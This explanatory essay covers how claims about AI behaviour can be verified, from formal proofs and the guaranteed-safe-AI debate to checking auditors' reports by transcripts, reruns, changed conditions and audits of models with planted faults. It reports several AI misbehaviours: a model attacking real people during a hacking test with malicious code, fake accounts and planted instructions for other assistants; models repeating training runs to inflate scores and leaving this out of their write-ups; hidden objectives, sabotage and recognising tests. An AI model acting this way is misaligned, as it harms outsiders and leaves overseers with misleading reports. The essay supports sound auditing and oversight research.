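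α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 questions about tiny transformers unsolved. Current language models are far larger, with billions of parameters, and every token they generate requires another pass through the network. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers for large networks are usually incomplete, meaning they may fail to prove a true property.

#### Proving something else

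Replacing the vague predicate with an exact one can make it easy to check but nearly useless. For example, a program can check any output for the sentence "I must hide my real goal". But a model that hides its aims well is the least likely to write this sentence, and a harmless model will write it when a user asks for a line of dialogue for a spy.

The property can hold regardless of the model. A few lines of code after the model could delete the phrase from every output, and a path check on those lines would prove that users never see it. The proof would be correct, but it would also hold for a model that deceives everybody. This is the same kind of error as an unfaithful translation of a sentence into logic, except that a person deliberately chose the wrong meaning because the right one was too hard to write down.

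Code outside the model can still enforce useful properties, such as the rule about approvals.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to extend this kind of guarantee to the physical world. In their approach, a world model describes what would result from each of the AI system's outputs, a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks the outputs against both. In the version that co-author Ammann describes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a powerful AI system does not act on the world directly, and its outputs must pass the check first.

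Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody can describe the relevant parts of the world precisely enough. His example is the Perseverance rover, whose engineers used formal verification to rule out certain failures in the software for landing on Mars. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so even perfect software would leave about 80 per cent of that risk.

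Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating it in a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says such proposals require "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

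Ammann replies that a world model can be an over-approximation. For example, proving that a machine never overheats only requires knowing that its temperature stays below some limit. For a virus, she suggests checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair lets the virus into a cell, the virus cannot infect anyone. Because this check is cautious, it would also block some useful gene therapies.

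This is a good answer to the demand for exact simulation, but the model then has to include every way harm can occur. Dickson also mentions DNA inserted directly into a cell with gene-editing tools, which the check on surface proteins would not cover. It's also unclear whether anyone can predict those protein interactions reliably enough for a proof. A commenter on Dickson's post defended the narrower aim of building machines that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. That would be much easier to specify, because a program can compare DNA sequences with a list.

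The two sides also disagree about what the approach promises. Dickson says its advocates expect proofs of a zero failure rate. Martinez Suñe responds that a specification may include probabilities, so the proof would put an upper bound on the risk. Ammann adds that a monitor should compare the world with the model's predictions and switch to a safer backup system if they diverge. A commenter on Ammann's post called the idea that useful over-approximations are feasible "risible" and argued that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. The second objection is weak because the guarantee depends on the world model, and the monitor can detect that the model is wrong.

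The sources disagree less about claims like "hides its aims" than their titles suggest. Dickson says that nobody should expect a proof that a chatbot never misinforms people, partly because a true photograph can mislead in the wrong context. Ammann agrees that the approach is unsuited to chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. She also says that the approach tries to contain an AI system, not to change its goals or thoughts.

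It might be possible to contain an AI system without knowing its aims. Ammann considers a system that hides messages or side effects in its solutions. If the verifier proves that a solution is correct and that no other exists, the system can only give that answer or decline, so it has almost no room to hide anything. Ammann's post does not answer two questions from another reader: what share of valuable work has unique answers that can be proved correct, and how anyone could over-approximate human psychology when the approach is meant for systems that might exploit that psychology.

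#### What has come of it

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested what language models can do when someone supplies the world model and the specification, using 105 problems about systems that follow known equations. In one problem, a point moves in a plane, and a controller can push it with limited force. The point starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never enter a disc of radius 1 centered at (2, 2).

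The language model proposed a rule for the controller and a circle of radius 1 around the origin as a boundary the point should not cross. This left four statements to prove: the controller respects its limits, the point starts inside the circle, the forbidden disc lies outside it, and the point moves inwards from every position on the circle. SMT solvers proved the first three. The fourth contains a cosine, and the only suitable solver timed out. A language model therefore wrote a proof in Lean, which passed on the third attempt.

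The system solved 81 of the 105 problems. SMT solvers alone would not have been enough for 22 of these. Dickson had accepted that AI would help with proofs but doubted that it would soon help with models and specifications. These results don't settle that doubt, because each problem already included the equations and forbidden regions.

Safeguarded AI was to be the largest test of the wider idea. Dalrymple led the programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. In November, ARIA (2025) published an interview about its decision to stop the second phase of the programme's machine-learning work. It did so because frontier models were improving so fast that many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive without a dedicated team. The decision is therefore not evidence that the approach failed, but it means that this team never tested the full workflow.

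According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has shifted to developing tools for building models and proofs, and will probably apply them first to cybersecurity and microelectronics. Programs and circuit designs already have exact semantics, so these applications avoid most of the difficulties Dickson raised.

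## Testing claims about AI behaviour that have no formal model

Suppose a language model acts as an auditor, examines the work of another model and produces this (invented) report:

> The coding assistant deceives users. In run 212 it told a user "All tests pass", although it had never run the tests. It did this because the user had said that a failure would delay the release.

No solver can use "deceives users" as a predicate, but a reviewer can break the report into smaller claims, as with a bug report. The claims here are that the assistant wrote the quoted words, that it had not run the tests, that the remark about the release caused the false statement, and that the assistant behaves this way in general. The table lists four checks in the order a reviewer would normally use them.

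| Check | Question | What it can refute |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Does the quoted passage exist, and does the log agree with the auditor's account? | an invented or misread incident |
| Rerun | Does the behaviour recur under the same conditions? | a claim that it is common |
| Changed conditions | Does the behaviour become rarer without the supposed cause? | the claimed cause |
| New cases | Does the claim predict what happens in situations the auditor has not seen? | a generalisation that goes too far |

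If the auditor reports that the assistant is honest, the evidence consists of runs in which nothing went wrong. This is much weaker evidence than an incident that someone can look up.

### Comparing the account with the log

A transcript records what a model read, wrote and did during a run. Suppose an LLM claims that the assistant in run 212 falsely reported running the tests, and quotes a message as evidence. A text search of the transcript shows whether the quoted words appear and who wrote them, and the log of commands shows whether the assistant ran the tests. Even if the quotation is genuine, the claim may be false, for instance if the user had asked for a sample status message.

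The reviewer should rely on the actions in the log, because the model's reasoning may make them look legitimate. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 when the model attacked people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, and planted instructions meant to trick other AI coding assistants. In its reasoning, the model called its targets "personas" that belonged to the exercise. Anthropic had a similar incident with the same model, and Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged it, because the model's reasoning made the actions look legitimate.

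An account can also mislead without containing a false sentence. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on AI chips to invent a better way of training a language model. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Both models made little progress and began to repeat nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

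A reviewer who checked each sentence of these write-ups might find nothing wrong. The reviewer would have to start from the log to catch the omission, for example by counting the training runs and comparing the total with the number in the write-up. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but only 15 per cent when Owen and Bye excluded the illegitimate part and compared the methods at equal training time.

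The logs also showed that GPT-6 Astra, which got the highest score, had borrowed from the human method without mentioning it in its write-up. While working, it had searched the code it was given for the method's abbreviation. Astra is a newer model and probably knew the method from its training data.

Even a complete log may not show whether a model intended to deceive. Transcripts show that Sol and Fable 5 both recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores, but Owen and Bye still consider it unclear how far the behaviour was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. A reviewer can confidently say that the write-ups left out the repeats, but can be less sure why.

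Choosing which transcripts to quote introduces another bias. Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, runs a model in simulated situations and picks out the most interesting transcripts. This is a sensible way to find problems, but a reviewer can't tell from the selected transcripts how common a problem is. The reviewer also needs the total number of runs and a counting rule fixed in advance.

### Running it again

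Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs from the same starting point can differ. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of AISI's 43 runs, or 21 per cent. If that is the true rate, a reviewer who reruns the task five times has a 31 per cent chance of seeing no such action. It takes 13 runs to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

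Rarer behaviour takes far more runs to reproduce. AISI's investigation centres on the one transcript of the nine with the fake accounts. If conduct that severe happens once in 43 runs, a reviewer needs almost 130 reruns for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it again. A few reruns without the behaviour can therefore refute the claim that the model usually does this, but the original transcript still shows that it did so once.

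An exact rerun may also be impossible. AISI could not responsibly expose the same maintainer to Mythos 5 again, so Järviniemi and colleagues had another AI tool, without internet access, make up realistic replies to the model's commands. This protects outsiders, but the rerun differs from the original in a way the model might notice.

### Changing the supposed cause

According to the invented report, the assistant falsely reported passing tests because of the user's remark about the release. A reviewer can test this by running the same task 100 times with the remark and 100 times without it. If the assistant makes the false report in 30 runs with the remark and 29 without, the remark has almost no effect. If it does so in 30 runs with the remark and only 5 without, the remark matters, although a third set of runs with a harmless remark of the same length would help rule out the effect of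 a longer prompt.

Järviniemi and colleagues used this approach on the Mythos 5 incident. An obvious explanation was that the model attacked because it mistook the maintainer for a simulated person. If it made this mistake because it lacked information, better information should have stopped the attack.

When a model's work on a long task no longer fits into its input, the software running it replaces the earlier part with a summary. In their experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue the task from the edited summary for up to 50 turns or asked it direct questions about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

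The added information changed Mythos 5's answers but not its behaviour in the task. After about four edits on average, it said more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 edits. Adding a section with instructions not to attack was much more effective, though the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

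This is strong evidence that Mythos 5 did not simply lack information. But the answers came from separate runs, so they do not show what the model believed during an attack. In the attacking runs, it may have convinced itself again that the maintainer was simulated.

Järviniemi and colleagues think that something like this happened, and call it a form of "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and counted how often models used them when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred from a file named CLAUDE.md that the maintainer was an AI agent, although people who use AI coding assistants keep such files too. All the invalid arguments they saw favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the attack to continue. Weak reasoning ability is an unlikely explanation, because less capable Anthropic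 models used fewer of these arguments. They also suggest that training had favoured completing tasks, but they have only indirect evidence for this because they lacked information about how the models were trained.

The wording of the question also affected the results. When the models were asked whether an attack would cause harm, six of the seven often attacked in situations where they said it would. When they were asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions. An auditor should therefore try several wordings before reporting that a model "knows" it is doing harm.

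### Predicting new cases

A claim that fits the transcripts it came from may not fit others. A fair test uses new situations, with the prediction and the criteria for what counts as an instance of the behaviour set in advance. For the coding assistant, someone could read the auditor's description and predict which of 50 new tasks the assistant will make a false claim in. If their predictions are no better than those of a person who hasn't read the description, it is not useful for predicting the assistant's behaviour.

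Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether the July attack was an isolated case by building 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target. They measured how often models tried to deliver malicious code to someone other than that target, such as the maintainer of an open-source project. They also categorised the reasons models gave when they held back.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
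|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

The results refute the claims that the incident was a freak event and that only Mythos 5 behaves this way. But all 100 situations were hacking exercises, so the results do not show how these models behave in other kinds of work.

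The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because its reasoning described the replies to its commands as fabricated in 89 per cent of runs. The model might act differently on a real network. The attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, and Mythos 5 had also described its targets as simulated when they were real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as simulated.

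A result found in one model may also fail to hold in another. Apollo Research and OpenAI devised a test for "reward seekers", models that learn to pursue whatever is rewarded in training instead of the intended task. The test uses made-up documents to teach a model what its grader prefers and what another authority, such as users or the law, prefers. The researchers repeat this with versions of the model from different stages of reinforcement learning and observe whose preferences it follows. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried this on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find that reinforcement learning made it a reward seeker. One failed replication does not refute the original result, but it is a good reason not to claim that the result holds for all models trained this way.

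### Audits in which the answer is known

These checks test individual claims. Researchers need models with known faults to measure how good an auditor is, so they plant the faults themselves.

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. For instance, it learned to add chocolate to recipes where it did not belong, because its training text described reward models as preferring such recipes. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams found the objective. The fourth, which could converse with the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

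Anthropic later had language models do the auditing, and *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes three such agents. The first investigates a model freely, using tools to converse with it, analyse data and inspect its internals. It succeeded in the auditing game only 13 per cent of the time. The second builds tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies. Anthropic found that 88 per cent of its tests measured what they should, but a high score on any of the other 12 per cent would be a false finding. The third holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, and it uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. These agents date from 2025, so current ones may do much better.

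Ten behaviours are too few for a precise estimate. If they were a random sample, detecting 7 of the 10 would be consistent with a true detection rate from 35 to 93 per cent. Anthropic has since released AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with planted behaviours, which researchers can also use to find out which tools help an auditing agent most.

Auditors also need to be tested on harmless models, because a detection rate doesn't show how often they raise false alarms. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but an auditor that wrongly flags harmless models half the time would still have a one-in-four chance of flagging neither.

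An auditor's accusations become less reliable as faults become rarer, as do the verdicts of the judges that check translations into Lean. If 5 models in 100 are deceptive, an auditor that detects 70 per cent of them and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the honest ones will be right in only 27 per cent of its accusations. A test in which every model has a planted fault cannot reveal this problem, because it includes no fault-free models that the auditor could wrongly flag.

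#### From planted faults to natural ones

A planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one, because researchers know it exists and usually make it strong enough to measure. A natural fault may appear only in rare circumstances that nobody has thought of. Natural faults can be easier to find in one respect, though, since a model that developed a fault by accident may not try to hide it. The models in the study by Treutlein and colleagues had learned to sabotage but not to hide it, so the result supports little beyond a claim about models that sabotage openly.

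There is some direct evidence that methods tested on planted faults also work on natural behaviours. Anthropic's conversation agent found natural behaviours that the company described when it released Claude 4, including a tendency towards expressions of "spiritual bliss". However, AISI came across the Mythos 5 attack while measuring hacking skill, not through an alignment audit. Finding planted faults shows that an auditor can find faults of that kind, and missing them is a strong reason not to trust it with subtler ones.

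Broad judgements are harder still. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between 40 and 60 per cent about 95 per cent of the time, so the best model was barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. An auditor's opinion that a safety plan is sound therefore deserves little weight unless it comes with evidence that someone can check.

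### What a clean record can establish

As with software bugs, one run can show that a behaviour occurs, but no number of runs without it can show that it never does. A solver can't check the remaining cases because there is no formal model of the behaviour.

Clean runs can still put an upper limit on how common the behaviour is. Suppose an auditor gives the coding assistant 300 tasks, drawn at random from one kind of work, and finds no false claim about tests. By the same calculation as for discarded bugs, the true rate is below about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At a rate of 1 per cent, an assistant that handled 100,000 such tasks a day would make 1,000 false claims a day.

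The limit applies only to tasks like those in the sample. If none of the 300 users mentioned a deadline, the runs are not evidence about users who do. The limit also assumes that the auditor recognises every false claim. If the auditor misses half of them, the limit rises to about 2 per cent.

A more serious problem is that the assistant may recognise tests. Suppose it noticed that 270 of the 300 tasks were tests and behaved well for that reason. Only the other 30 runs would then be informative, and they would put an upper limit of about 10 per cent on the rate of bad behaviour. If it recognised all 300, the runs would set no limit on how often it behaves badly when it thinks nobody is testing it.

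Järviniemi and colleagues had this problem with the newer Anthropic models in the table. These models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that they were in an alignment test. The drop in attacks might come from better alignment or from better recognition of tests, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Asking the models afterwards does not settle whether they noticed the test during the run. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2 per cent of runs, but when the researchers asked it about the purpose of the exercise, 45 per cent of its answers identified an alignment test. Some of those answers may be guesses prompted by the question.

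The two models with no attempted deliveries held back for different reasons. GPT-5.5 did so mainly because of practical obstacles, so it might attack where an attack is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be out of scope or harmful, which is more reassuring if it would reason the same way outside a test.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* and reported no confirmed sabotage. That wording is better than "the models do not sabotage" because it describes what a search found. UK AISI also acknowledges that a sophisticated model might sabotage only when confident of success, and that the evaluation method might not catch this.

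A search can also miss part of the material. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts from hacking tests in which its models might have had internet access. The scan found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. It missed another set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident.

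Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. Finding known cases again is a good test of a search, but four is a small sample, and a scan that missed half of all incidents would still have about a 6 per cent chance of finding all four.

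### Descriptions of a model's internal activity

If a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its output, an auditor may want to look at its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers at Anthropic have trained language models to answer questions about their own activations in ordinary language. They then tested the models on tasks very different from the training, such as finding misalignment that someone had introduced through further training.

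Such a tool might report that "the model suspects a test". This is another claim by a language model, and there is no passage to look up, because activations contain no words. A reviewer can still adapt the other checks:

- Give a second model only the visible text and ask it what the first model suspects. If its answers are just as accurate, the description may be a guess from the text.
- Feed the tool activations from a different run. If the description stays the same, it does not depend on the activations.
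- Suppress the pattern that supposedly represents the suspicion and run the model again. If the description is right and the suspicion affects behaviour, the behaviour should change.

The third check is the most informative but the hardest to interpret, because suppressing a pattern can disturb other things the model is doing.

Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable, and that Anthropic already runs production monitors based on such tools. His team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They can therefore help flag suspicious runs for closer examination, but a harmless description is a poor reason to skip a run.

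### METR's review of a claim that risk is low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a much broader negative claim, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models is low. It divides the argument into eight claims, one of which is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests.

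A second kind of evidence helps most when it is unlikely to fail in the same cases as the first. Suppose two tests would each miss a misaligned model one time in five. If the misses are independent, both tests miss it only one time in 25. If the model passes both for the same reason, such as recognising that they are tests, both still miss it one time in five, and the second test adds nothing. One of the limitations Anthropic lists in the report is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

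Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

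The distinction matters because an argument based on a model's limited abilities weakens as models become more capable. It also depends on tests of ability, which may understate what a model can do. Anthropic names this as another limitation.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so an outsider with only the public version would have reached a more favourable view.

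Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to speak of "verifying" or "auditing" such claims, because companies do not yet make structured, standard claims that anyone could confirm or refute. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but she notes it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them. A claim such as "in 300 tasks of this kind, we found no false report of test results" is much narrower than "the risk is low", but an outsider with the transcripts can check it, rerun the tasks and find where it stops being true.
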